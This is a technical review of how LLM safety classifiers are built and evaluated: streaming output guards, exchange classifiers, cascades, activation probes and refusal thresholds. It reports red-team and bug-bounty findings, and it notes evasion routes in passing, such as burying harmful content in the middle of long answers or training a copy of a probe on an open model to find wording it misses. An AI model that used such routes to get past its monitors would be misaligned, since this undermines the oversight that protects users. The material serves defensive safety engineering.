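SentGuard splits the guarded model's output at punctuation into short pieces, averaging about ten tokens, and checks each piece before showing it to the user. The model writes the next piece during the check, so the user notices little delay.

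For training, the team built StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. Each partial conversation has a label for what it contains so far: safe, uncertain or unsafe. The team took more partial answers from around the sentence where harm first appears, since that is where the guard has to change its verdict. SentGuard first learns from complete answers. It then learns from complete and partial ones together, with the partial ones weighted four times as heavily. (The paper calls this weight λ too, but it has nothing to do with Anthropic's.)

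Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. Its F1 on complete answers averaged 88.7, almost the same as the 88.5 of the full-answer Qwen3Guard model. One of the five benchmarks is StreamSafe's own test set, on which SentGuard has a natural advantage. The other four allow a fairer comparison with the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model:

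| Average over four outside benchmarks | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged within two sentences | 90.7% | 77.8% |
| Safe answers flagged at any point | 8.1% | 8.5% |

SentGuard is clearly faster by this measure, with about the same rate of false alarms. But the measure counts sentences from the start of the answer, not from the start of the harm. SentGuard also reads the user's question, and a guard that judged only the question would appear very fast too. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged 83.45% of the unsafe answers at the first sentence, which could mean that most were harmful from the start or that SentGuard flagged them because of the question. Testing on matched pairs like Astroware's would distinguish between these explanations.

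Yu and colleagues also trained a version on complete answers only. On WildGuardTest, it flagged 61.27% of unsafe answers within two sentences, while the version trained on both partial and complete answers flagged 88.73%. This supports training on partial answers, as Anthropic does, although Anthropic labels them differently. The team argues that the improvement doesn't come just from a lower threshold because it persists at later sentences, but a lower threshold would also raise detection at every sentence. The comparison would be more convincing with the false-positive rates of both versions.

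Speed may matter as much as accuracy when choosing whether to check text by sentence or by token. Each SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds. In a simulation, the checks ran while the model generated text, so they added only 36 milliseconds in total at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, they added about 100 milliseconds.

Lenin and colleagues give a much smaller figure for HaloGuard 2.0, 0.37 milliseconds per token for each stream. This is the 23.7-millisecond step time divided by the 64 answers that the guard processes at once, so each answer still gets only one new score every 23.7 milliseconds, or about 42 a second. A guarded model that writes faster than this will outpace the guard unless the stream waits or the guard scores several tokens in one step. Lenin and colleagues mention an optimisation that would speed up the single-answer case, but they had not applied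 it.

Long answers are another problem for HaloGuard 2.0, because it was trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. For longer text, it scores one section from the start and one from the end, which together cover about twice that length. An attacker could ask for a much longer answer with the harmful part in the middle. During streaming, the end of the answer also isn't known yet, so the second section would have to move along with the text.

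### Annotated tokens and other alternatives

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduces the Streaming Content Monitor and FineHarm, a dataset for training it. Earlier datasets that mark the exact harmful words mostly contain short posts by people, which are unlike a chatbot's long answers. According to *Kelp* (2025), which presents a competing guard, FineHarm has about 29,000 prompts and answers with labels on individual tokens. *Kelp* criticises the monitor for depending on these detailed labels, and points out that the answers come from various models, not the one the guard protects.

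A later study, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), suggests that this kind of training matters a great deal. It applied several rules for raising an alarm to the monitor's scores on FineHarm, and also tested the rules on a collection of Anthropic red-teaming conversations. All the rules kept false alarms under control, but the share of harmful answers they detected depended strongly on whether the scorer had been trained for that streaming task, so a good rule can't make up for poor token scores.

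Other projects try to avoid token labels. *Safe responses matter* (2026) uses multiple-instance learning, which treats an answer as a bag of tokens with a single label. A harmful label means that something in the bag is harmful but doesn't identify what, and the classifier learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Anthropic's running maximum is based on a similar idea, since the highest-scoring token determines the score for the whole answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026) presents a streaming guard that needs neither token labels nor any training of its own.

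The guards differ most clearly in how they label the harmless-looking start of an answer that later turns harmful:

| Guard | Label for that start | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's output classifier | harmful | label of the whole answer |
| HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual | harmful | label of the whole answer |
| HaloGuard 2.0, English | safe | a judge's quotation, or generation in two parts |
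| Qwen3Guard-Stream | safe | continuations by other models, then a judge |
| SentGuard | safe or uncertain | annotation of the partial answer |

The multilingual HaloGuard 2.0 is closest of these to Anthropic's direct reading, apparently out of necessity, because its public training data has labels only for whole answers. It leaves out the running maximum and the next-token term. It scores 83.1 F1 on translated answers in 17 languages, while the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model scores 75.8. Astroware again built corrective data from failures on the same benchmark, so the margin is probably too large. Still, the result suggests that whole-answer labels can be enough for good overall accuracy, though it provides no evidence on timing.

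Of the guards in the table, only Anthropic's uses the 2025 loss. Lenin and colleagues cite the 2025 paper and describe its method of training a classifier to predict the whole answer's label from each prefix, but they use a different loss for their own guard. SentGuard doesn't cite the paper.

These papers also don't use the same model and data to compare Anthropic's labels with labels that mark where the harm starts. A small team could run that comparison with HaloGuard's generation method, because answers written in two parts have both kinds of label. The team would need to measure how much harmful text gets through before each version of the classifier flags it, with both versions at the same false-positive rate.

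## Exchange classifiers, cascades and activation probes

An answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the question. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 system therefore replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the whole conversation. This made the system harder to get past but also increased the compute needed to run it, and most of their paper is about reducing that compute.

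### One classifier for both sides

The exchange classifier first scores the user's message alone, as an input classifier does. Once the guarded model starts to answer, the classifier scores the conversation again after each batch of tokens, and the system can stop the answer after any of these checks. The server keeps the intermediate results from earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time.

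Anthropic found that its input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, also judged exchanges well, so it used the model unchanged as its exchange classifier. This may be partly because the 2025 template tells the classifier to check whether any turn requests or provides dangerous information. A team that has rebuilt the input classifier may therefore be able to use it on exchanges without further training, provided its training conversations include answers. HaloGuard 1.0 was trained only on prompts, so it would probably need more training.

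The exchange classifier takes about 50% more compute to run than the older pair, because a Haiku-sized model has replaced the smaller one that read the answers. Anthropic could have kept an answer-only classifier as an extra layer but chose the simpler design.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by how many high-risk vulnerabilities human attackers found in each. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

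| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Running cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older design, but its rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the two designs were equally vulnerable per query, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance.

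The three newer systems all read the answer together with the question, so their results can be combined, which makes the evidence stronger. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in them in 993,000 queries. If the older and newer systems were equally vulnerable, a split this favourable to the newer ones would occur less than 5% of the time. However, the systems also differed in other ways. The older one guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the others guarded later models, and the two cascades used newer classifiers.

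Anthropic also changed the attack programme before testing the cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with their grading rubrics. The rubrics and the larger reward should have helped the attackers, but the new questions could have been easier or harder. The query counts also leave out any user for whom the classifiers blocked 5% of queries or fewer, a rule meant to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. This rule would exclude more users if a classifier blocked less, so the query count used as the denominator depends partly on the system under test.

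Attackers found one universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier after 100 hours of work. Bounty participants found none for the two-classifier cascade, but expert red teamers outside the bounty found some through substantial effort and with automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### A cheap classifier in front of a costly one

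In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't interrupt the user, so the first stage can be weaker and flag exchanges more readily than a classifier that blocks text itself.

Anthropic fine-tuned the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage is an unnamed internal model of about a third of the size and cost, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

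1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

The first stage accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

They also report that the cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving comes from the updated second-stage model and its faster software, which give a threefold reduction even without a first stage. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, a little less than the 2.3 that the calculation above implies. A team that puts a smaller model in front of its existing classifier should therefore roughly halve its compute use.

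The main risk is that the second stage never checks what the first stage lets through. Anthropic limited this risk by setting the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming collections, which outsiders don't have.

The first stage accounts for most of the compute, so passing less traffic to the second stage would reduce the total only slightly. The next reduction had to come from a first stage that used much less compute.

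### Reusing the guarded model's own computation

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The guarded model already computes them to write its answer, so a probe adds very little computation.

Anthropic had already tried this in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested several ways of detecting prompts about biological weapons with models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They tested three kinds of probe:

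- The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens and scores the average. It does badly on long prompts, where a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average.
- The moving-average probe learns in the same way but then scores every token separately. It keeps a running score, made up half of the latest token's score and half of the previous running score, and uses the highest value it reaches.
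- The suffix probe adds a question about biological harm after the prompt and reads the activations at the last token of that question.

They also retrained the model's last layer as a classifier and left the other layers alone. The post compares all of these with separate classifiers of different sizes:

| Method | Assumed cost (share of the guarded model's) | Comparable separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
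| Mean probe | 0.1% | worse than the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | the one costing 25% |

A cascade with either the moving-average probe or the single retrained layer as its first stage and the largest classifier as its second cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The compute figures are partly illustrative, because Anthropic would not reveal the architecture of its models.

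Nobody attacked these classifiers directly. The human attacks in the test set came from people trying to get past a different system, so the results don't show how a probe would hold up against someone trying to fool it.

The post also gives some of the training figures missing from the 2025 paper. The training set, an early version of the data used in that paper, had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. That is about 35,000 harmful prompts for a single subject, more than twice HaloGuard's average per policy. The researchers trained on the set for one epoch with a batch size of 32. The final dataset may have been much larger, but these figures give a team working on one subject a rough starting point.

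Models with only a few retrained layers scored much worse on data like the training set than fully trained models that did equally well on attacks. A team that chose between them by validation loss, the usual method, could therefore discard a good classifier. The best-performing classifier in the post started from an assistant model, whereas the 2025 paper found that base models worked better. The two experiments used different models and data, but the conflict is another reason for a rebuild to test both kinds of starting model.

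### A probe that scores every token

The moving-average probe trains on whole-text averages but classifies single tokens when in use. For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues designed a three-part loss that trains the probe on the task it will perform.

The first is a linear score. At token t, the probe joins the activations of all the model's layers into one long list, ψ(t). It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

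z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

W is the list of weights and b is a constant. A standard formula, the sigmoid, turns the score into a probability of harm. A score of 0 gives 50%, 4 gives 98% and −4 gives 2%.

The second part averages the scores over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M

Anthropic averaged the scores over M = 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −1, the average is about −0.4, so a single alarming word doesn't make the probe classify the text as harmful. The probe makes its first prediction at token 16, or at the last token if the text is shorter.

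The third part decides how much each position counts towards the loss:

w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / [sum of exp(z̄(s)/τ) over all positions s]

loss = sum over t of w(t) × BCE(y, p(t))

Here y is the label of the whole exchange, p(t) is the probability from the averaged score, and BCE is the cross-entropy from the output classifier's loss. The weights add up to 1 and are largest where the probe is most confident of harm. If the temperature τ is close to zero, only the highest-scoring position counts, and if it is very large, all positions count equally. Anthropic set τ to 1.

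For an exchange with only four positions and averaged scores of −4, −4, 0 and 4, the weights are about 0.0003, 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.981.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.19 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.19 | 3.96 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to score the harmless opening low and the end high. Equal weights still penalise it heavily for the opening, while Anthropic's weights barely do. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and Anthropic's weights penalise it more than three times as heavily as equal weights do. That heavier penalty suits a streaming guard.

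A probe that gives every token in a harmful exchange a low score still incurs a large loss, because the weights are relative and some position always has weight.

The 2025 output classifier learned to predict from the opening of an answer whether the answer would be harmful, whereas the new probe can wait until it has seen some evidence. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with the older running-maximum loss, with and without the gradual change from direct scores, and both versions did worse than the new probe. They don't report the same comparison for a fine-tuned language model, so a team rebuilding the output classifier can't assume that the new loss would be better for that model too.

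Further tests removed parts of the method one at a time. Probes with neither the sliding window nor the weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. Reading all the layers brought the share of successful attacks down to about 1.4%, and reading fewer always did worse.

Anthropic trained the probe on graded scores from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, but plain harmful and harmless labels from the synthetic data pipeline worked about as well. Outsiders can therefore train a probe without first training a large classifier to label their data.

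An activation probe takes very little compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers tried to obtain dangerous information. At the same refusal rate on ordinary chats, the probe stopped more attacks than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more scientific requests that were harmless, which could be a serious problem for an operator whose users are chemists or biologists.

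The probe and the Haiku classifier tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also worked better than averaging two external classifiers, whose scores were more alike. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to test it, which makes all the pairs look somewhat better than they are. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and Haiku, so their advantage doesn't depend on careful tuning.

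In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. For those exchanges, the deciding score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25. Anyone building a rebuild should check the range of its scores before copying these weights. If its probe produced scores between −20 and 20 and its classifier produced scores between −3 and 3, the probe's score would determine the result in nearly every case.

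Cunningham and colleagues report that this system uses 3.5% as much computation as the older pair of classifiers. Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% is relative to the computation of the guarded model, for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The final system refused slightly more production traffic than the plain cascade (0.050% compared with 0.036%), though Anthropic measured the two rates in different periods.

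Participants in the attack programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. With only one vulnerability found, the apparent improvement over the other two exchange-based systems could easily be chance. The results suggest that Anthropic cut computation about fortyfold from the single exchange classifier without making the guard much weaker.

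Google DeepMind reached a similar design independently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) puts a probe in front of a prompted language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to the language model. When the language model judged about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

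In their experiments, probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, a problem that a small team is also likely to meet. Training on long texts cost more than ten times as much, so the team instead changed how the probe combines token scores. One of its designs takes the highest score instead of a weighted average, so that a long harmless text can't dilute a short harmful passage. Anthropic's comparison of probes and classifiers used texts of at most 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic's probe works on longer ones.

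### Why probes suit open models

Anyone who downloads an open model can read its activations, while a customer of a commercial API usually sees only text. Building a probe for an open model therefore requires nothing from Anthropic except the method and some training data. A small operator who uses a probe also does not have to run a second language model on all traffic, although the serving software has to pass the activations to the probe.

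Several open projects have found that the approach works in principle. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B that reached F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on Aegis 2.0. The paper concludes that the model stores safety information in a linearly separable form, but its probes have 12.6 million parameters. A linear probe on one layer would need only a few thousand, so these results don't show that one would do as well.

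In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) present SIREN, a guard that selects informative neurons from many layers and learns how much weight to give each layer. They report that it beats leading open guard models with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. SIREN is an independent design, but its use of many layers fits Anthropic's finding that probes do best when they read every layer.

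The drawback is that each model needs its own probe. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares probes for Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models. Each probe separated harmful from harmless text well on data like its training set, yet the weights of any two probes were almost completely unrelated. This is not very surprising, because a given position in one model's activations has no fixed relation to the same position in another's. An operator who changes models has to train a new probe, but the same data and method should work again.

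A fine-tuned copy of a model may not need a new probe. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to understand encoded text and kept the probe they had trained on the original model. Before the fine-tuning, the model couldn't read encoded text, and the probe performed close to chance on it. Afterward, the probe ranked a harmful exchange above a harmless one up to 98.85% of the time. This is encouraging for open models, which people often fine-tune, but a test of one kind of fine-tuning on one model isn't enough to rely on.

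Open weights also help attackers. Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are harder to manipulate than its output, but that argument is weaker when an attacker can download the model, train a similar probe and search for wording that it misses. He et al. did not test their probes against such attackers and list this as a limitation. Kramár et al. say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. A private probe on a public model should therefore be tested against adaptive attacks before anyone relies on it.

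### Anthropic's loss on Llama, Qwen and Gemma

He et al. provide the most direct test of the 2026 loss on open models. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with Anthropic's settings of M = 16 and τ = 1. The test is only partly independent, because the 2026 paper's two lead authors, Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, also co-wrote this one. The data is also only partly open. Some comes from Anthropic's red teaming, and a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the chemistry examples using rules from the published chemical-weapons constitution.

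The researchers thought Anthropic's weighting let a few alarming words dominate, which would cause false alarms in expert conversations. Their alternative scores each exchange by the average of its eight highest-scoring windows. It also adds a penalty when scores within a harmless exchange vary too much. They measured performance by the area under the curve of true-positive against false-positive rates, with false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. This gives more weight to the low rates an operator would accept, and a perfect probe scores 100%.

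| Chemistry tests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loss | 78.9% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Eight windows with the penalty | 81.7% | 76.2% | 78.1% |

The new loss is better on all three models, but the gains are small. On Llama, the gain is about the same size as the variation between training runs. The paper's text gives larger gains (4.0 points for Llama and 7.9 for Qwen) that don't match its results tables.

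The explanation for the gains is also questionable. The paper presents the eight windows as separate pieces of evidence, but neighbouring windows share fifteen of their sixteen tokens. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, so all eight could come from one suspicious sentence.

Anthropic's loss therefore works on open models, and the choice of loss seems to matter less than the choice of activations. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, which processes the result. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which most earlier probes read. In the chemistry tests, probes of the new type scored between 6.6 and 12 points higher when they read the MLP outputs than when they read the residual stream. In the biology tests, attention outputs worked best for Llama and Gemma, while MLP outputs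 worked best for Qwen. A team with limited time should probably compare activations before experimenting with the loss.

The score also depends heavily on the harmless text in the test. The probe trained on Llama with Anthropic's loss scored 99.8% when the harmless items were exam questions from MMLU and 83.7% when they were ordinary chats about subjects other than chemistry. It scored only 63.9% when they were ordinary chats about chemistry, a weakness that a builder would miss by testing only on general conversation. This is consistent with Anthropic's observation that its own probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than its classifiers did.

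He and colleagues also fine-tuned the open models as classifiers, using LoRA. On Llama, their probe matched the fine-tuned classifier in biology and beat it in chemistry. On a broader set of high-stakes conversations, which were much shorter and had a looser definition of the target, the probe scored 66.5% and the classifier 74.0%. A probe seems a reasonable first choice for a narrow policy, but a less obvious one for a general guard.

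### Two open projects modelled on the 2026 design

superagent-ai's *Open Constitution* is a small Python project for what it calls "Anthropic-style activation probes on open-weight models". Despite the name, it covers the probe and the code around it, which makes it a rebuild of one part of the design.

| Part | 2026 paper | *Open Constitution* |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 4 in experiments, Sonnet 4.5 in production | Gemma 4 E2B by default |
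| What the probe reads | activations from all layers | hidden-state activations |
| Type of probe | linear | linear |
| What it learns to separate | harmful and harmless exchanges | unsafe and safe exchanges |
| When the score rises | passes the exchange to a classifier | pauses or escalates |

The basic structure is the same. The project's summary of its functions doesn't mention the sliding window or the weighted loss. Anyone who adopts the code should check how it handles both, because Anthropic's own probe did worst without them. superagent-ai describes the project as a research prototype that isn't ready for production. It is probably most useful as a starting point for a team that would otherwise have to write the code for collecting activations and interrupting generation.

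A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *refusal direction abliteration in falcon3 1b instruct*, describes a rebuild of the cascade on an open model with one billion parameters. The first stage reads a signature of 36 numbers from the model's activations, far fewer than Anthropic's probe reads. A slower check that generates text handles what the first stage passes on. The post describes the system as an independent implementation of Anthropic's two-stage architecture and reports the same trade-off between cost and accuracy. The cost saving is easier to reproduce than Anthropic's claim that attackers still couldn't get through, since almost any cheap filter reduces the traffic to an expensive one.

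### Settings that Anthropic has not published

Anthropic did not release the weights, data or code for the 2026 system, or the CBRN constitution behind it. The paper describes the probe more fully than the rest of the system, but anyone attempting a rebuild still has to choose several settings.

- **Which activations the probe reads.** The paper mentions activations from every layer but doesn't say whether they come from the residual stream, the attention part or the MLP part. On He and colleagues' results, this choice can matter more than any other on the list.
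- **The moving average used in deployment.** The running probe replaces the sliding window with a moving average, which needs to store only one number. The paper doesn't give the weight of the newest token. A common conversion, 2/(M + 1), gives about 0.12 for a 16-token window, and He and colleagues used 0.1. The 2025 post used 0.5, which forgets earlier tokens much faster.
- **How training treats the weights w(t).** The formula doesn't show whether they count as constants when the probe is updated. If they do, each update pushes the harmless opening of a harmful exchange very slightly towards "harmful". If they don't, it can push the opening the other way.
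- **The optimiser settings.** He and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 128 and up to 20 passes through the data, all on a single H200 processor.
- **How often the exchange classifier checks an answer.** The paper says that it reads tokens in batches but not how large they are. If the classifier still uses the 2025 template, it has to process the closing question again at every check, so small batches cost more and large ones let more text through before the system can react.

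Storage can also be a problem, because the activations of every layer for every token take up far more space than the text. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to save and reload them, and trained several versions of the probe at once on the same activations. Kramár and colleagues, who read only one layer, found it easier to load the activations once and reuse them. A rebuild that reads every layer, as Anthropic's probe does, will probably have to recompute them.

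## Setting the thresholds

The same trained classifier can be strict or lax, depending on its threshold. Suppose it scores 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless conversations. With a threshold of 0.5, it might block 980 attacks and 400 harmless conversations. With a threshold of 0.95, it might block 800 attacks and 10 harmless conversations. The lower threshold would frustrate users, who would hardly notice the higher one. Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of traffic, partly because of its thresholds. Sharma and colleagues say they favoured robustness when setting them, as well as in the prototype's design.

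The operator has to find the threshold by measuring what the classifier does on realistic traffic, rather than defaulting to 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a text that scores 0.5 should fit equally well in either half. But in traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, that text is still almost certainly harmless. Even if the classifier's probabilities were perfect for its training mix, a text would need a score of about 0.9999 before it was more likely harmful than not.

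### One limit for two classifiers

The 2025 system blocks a conversation if either classifier flags it, so the false alarms of both count towards one total. These invented figures show three ways to stay within a limit of 50 blocks per 10,000 harmless conversations:

| Method | Input threshold | Output threshold | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks caught out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
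| Give each classifier the whole limit | 0.75 | 0.60 | 72 | 935 |
| Give each classifier half the limit | 0.90 | 0.75 | 32 | 870 |
| Search over pairs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50 | 915 |

With the first method, the input classifier blocks 35 harmless conversations and the output classifier blocks 45. Each is within the limit, but they mostly block different conversations, so together they exceed it. Giving each classifier half the limit keeps the system within it but leaves 18 permitted blocks unused. Only a search over pairs of thresholds uses the full limit to catch as many attacks as possible.

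Sharma and colleagues ran such a search. They swept over combinations of the two thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while the full system met three limits:

- at most 0.5% added false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat
- at most 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat queries
- at most 5% added false positives on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse

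An added false positive is a harmless conversation that the classifier blocks but the unguarded model would have answered. A false alarm on a prompt the model refuses anyway does not count. A team guarding a model that refuses less often would have fewer false alarms excluded this way, so it might need higher thresholds to stay within the same limits.

Sharma and colleagues don't explain why the single-turn limit is so much looser than the multi-turn one, or why they state it as a total rather than an increase. They also don't report which limit determined the final pair.

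The search takes little computing. A team can run each conversation once and store the input score, the highest output score and whether the guarded model refused. Trying 100 values for each of the two thresholds then takes 10,000 quick calculations on the stored results.

Sharma and colleagues appear to report their results on the same attacks they used in the search. With thousands of attempts and only two numbers to fit, this probably inflated the results very little. Anyone rebuilding the classifiers with 100 attacks would run a greater risk of inflated results, and should keep some attacks out of the search to test the chosen pair.

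### The stricter target of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the three limits with one. They set the thresholds of the older pair and of the exchange classifier so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Many combinations of thresholds would give the older pair that rate, and the paper doesn't describe how they chose among them. An exchange classifier avoids this problem because it needs only one threshold.

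A cascade again has two thresholds. The second stage decides whether to block, so Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat when that stage is used alone. They set the first stage's threshold to flag "the vast majority" of their internal red-teaming examples.

Anthropic doesn't put a number on "the vast majority" of attacks that the first stage should flag, so a rebuild has to choose its own. This number limits the whole system, because the second stage only sees what the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%.

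WildChat contains some harmful conversations, and correctly blocking them also counts toward the 0.1% target. In a sample of 10,000, the target allows only ten blocked conversations, so a team can read them all. If four turn out to be harmful, the team should remove them from the sample and lower the threshold until the system blocks ten harmless ones.

The systems refused a smaller share of Anthropic's production traffic than of WildChat, so the WildChat rates somewhat overestimated refusals for Claude's users. In production, the older pair refused 0.073%, the exchange classifier 0.038% and the two-classifier cascade 0.036%. The size of the overestimate varied, since the older pair's production rate was almost twice the exchange classifier's even though both had the same target. Some of that difference may come from timing, because Anthropic measured each rate in the first week after deploying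 the system.

For the final system with the probe, Cunningham and colleagues report the production rate but not the target behind either threshold.

### What a rebuild can copy

| Part of the procedure | Available to outsiders? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The search rule and its limits | yes | none needed |
| WildChat and OR-Bench | yes, but not Anthropic's samples | a new random sample |
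| The threshold values | no | the result of a new search |
| The jailbreak set and internal red-teaming data | no | attacks built from published techniques, plus human attempts |
| Claude.ai traffic | no | the operator's own traffic |

Of the missing details, the threshold values matter least. The same score, such as 0.8, can mean different things in classifiers with different weights, so Anthropic's thresholds would be useless in a rebuild.

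The jailbreak set is a greater loss because the search depends on it. If a team's attacks are all crude, almost any pair of thresholds will catch them, and the team can't use the search to tell a good pair from a bad one. Likewise, a threshold in a cascade's first stage that flags 99% of crude attacks may let disguised ones through.

An operator with users can use its own traffic in place of Claude.ai's. A shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score live traffic without blocking it, gives the operator realistic scores. Anthropic ran one for a month before reporting the final system's refusal rate. A project without users has to rely on public logs.

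### How many conversations a low rate requires

Low refusal rates are hard to measure because refusals are so rare. For a simple proportion, such as the 2025 paper's 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, the usual 95% interval is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of conversations),

which gives roughly 0.21% to 0.55%. The true rate could easily be half as high again as the reported 0.38%.

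The simple interval may be too narrow, because 0.38 is the difference between two refusal rates, and chance affects both if the guarded and unguarded systems wrote separate answers. If the unguarded model refused 3% of conversations, to take an invented figure, the interval for the increase would run from about −0.3 to 1.1 points. A calculation like this would explain why Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant, even though the simple interval of 0.21% to 0.55% excludes zero.

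At the 2026 rates, a sample of 5,000 is nearly useless. The table assumes a true rate of 0.05%:

| Harmless conversations | Expected false alarms | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.5 | ±0.062 |
| 50,000 | 25 | ±0.020 |
| 192,000 | 96 | ±0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | ±0.004 |

In the first row, the margin is larger than the rate. A team with 5,000 conversations would see no false alarms about 8% of the time, and might conclude that its system never makes them. Measuring the rate to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 192,000 conversations, which is more than six months of traffic for an operator with 1,000 conversations a day. These figures assume that the conversations are independent, so the real margin is wider if, for example, one chemist contributes 50 of them.

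Choosing a threshold raises the same difficulty. A threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of 10,000 conversations depends on the ten highest scores, which would differ in another sample. The resulting system could plausibly refuse from 0.04% to 0.16% of similar traffic.

A small project can use most of WildChat's roughly one million conversations to measure a 0.1% rate to within 0.01 percentage points. This reduces only the sampling error, though, and the project's own users may differ from WildChat's. It can also accept a looser target and use 5,000 conversations to measure a 1% rate to within about 0.3 points, which is good enough for a research prototype.

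A team that only wants to show that its false-alarm rate is low needs less data. If a random sample of 3,000 harmless conversations produces no false alarms, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

### Low averages and the chemists

False alarms don't fall evenly on users. A limit of 0.5% permits 50 blocks in 10,000 conversations, and if only 100 of those conversations concern chemistry, a system could block half of them and still meet the limit. The chemical-weapons classifiers were nowhere near that bad, but their refusals varied greatly with the kind of text:

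| Harmless text | Blocked by the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4 points more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

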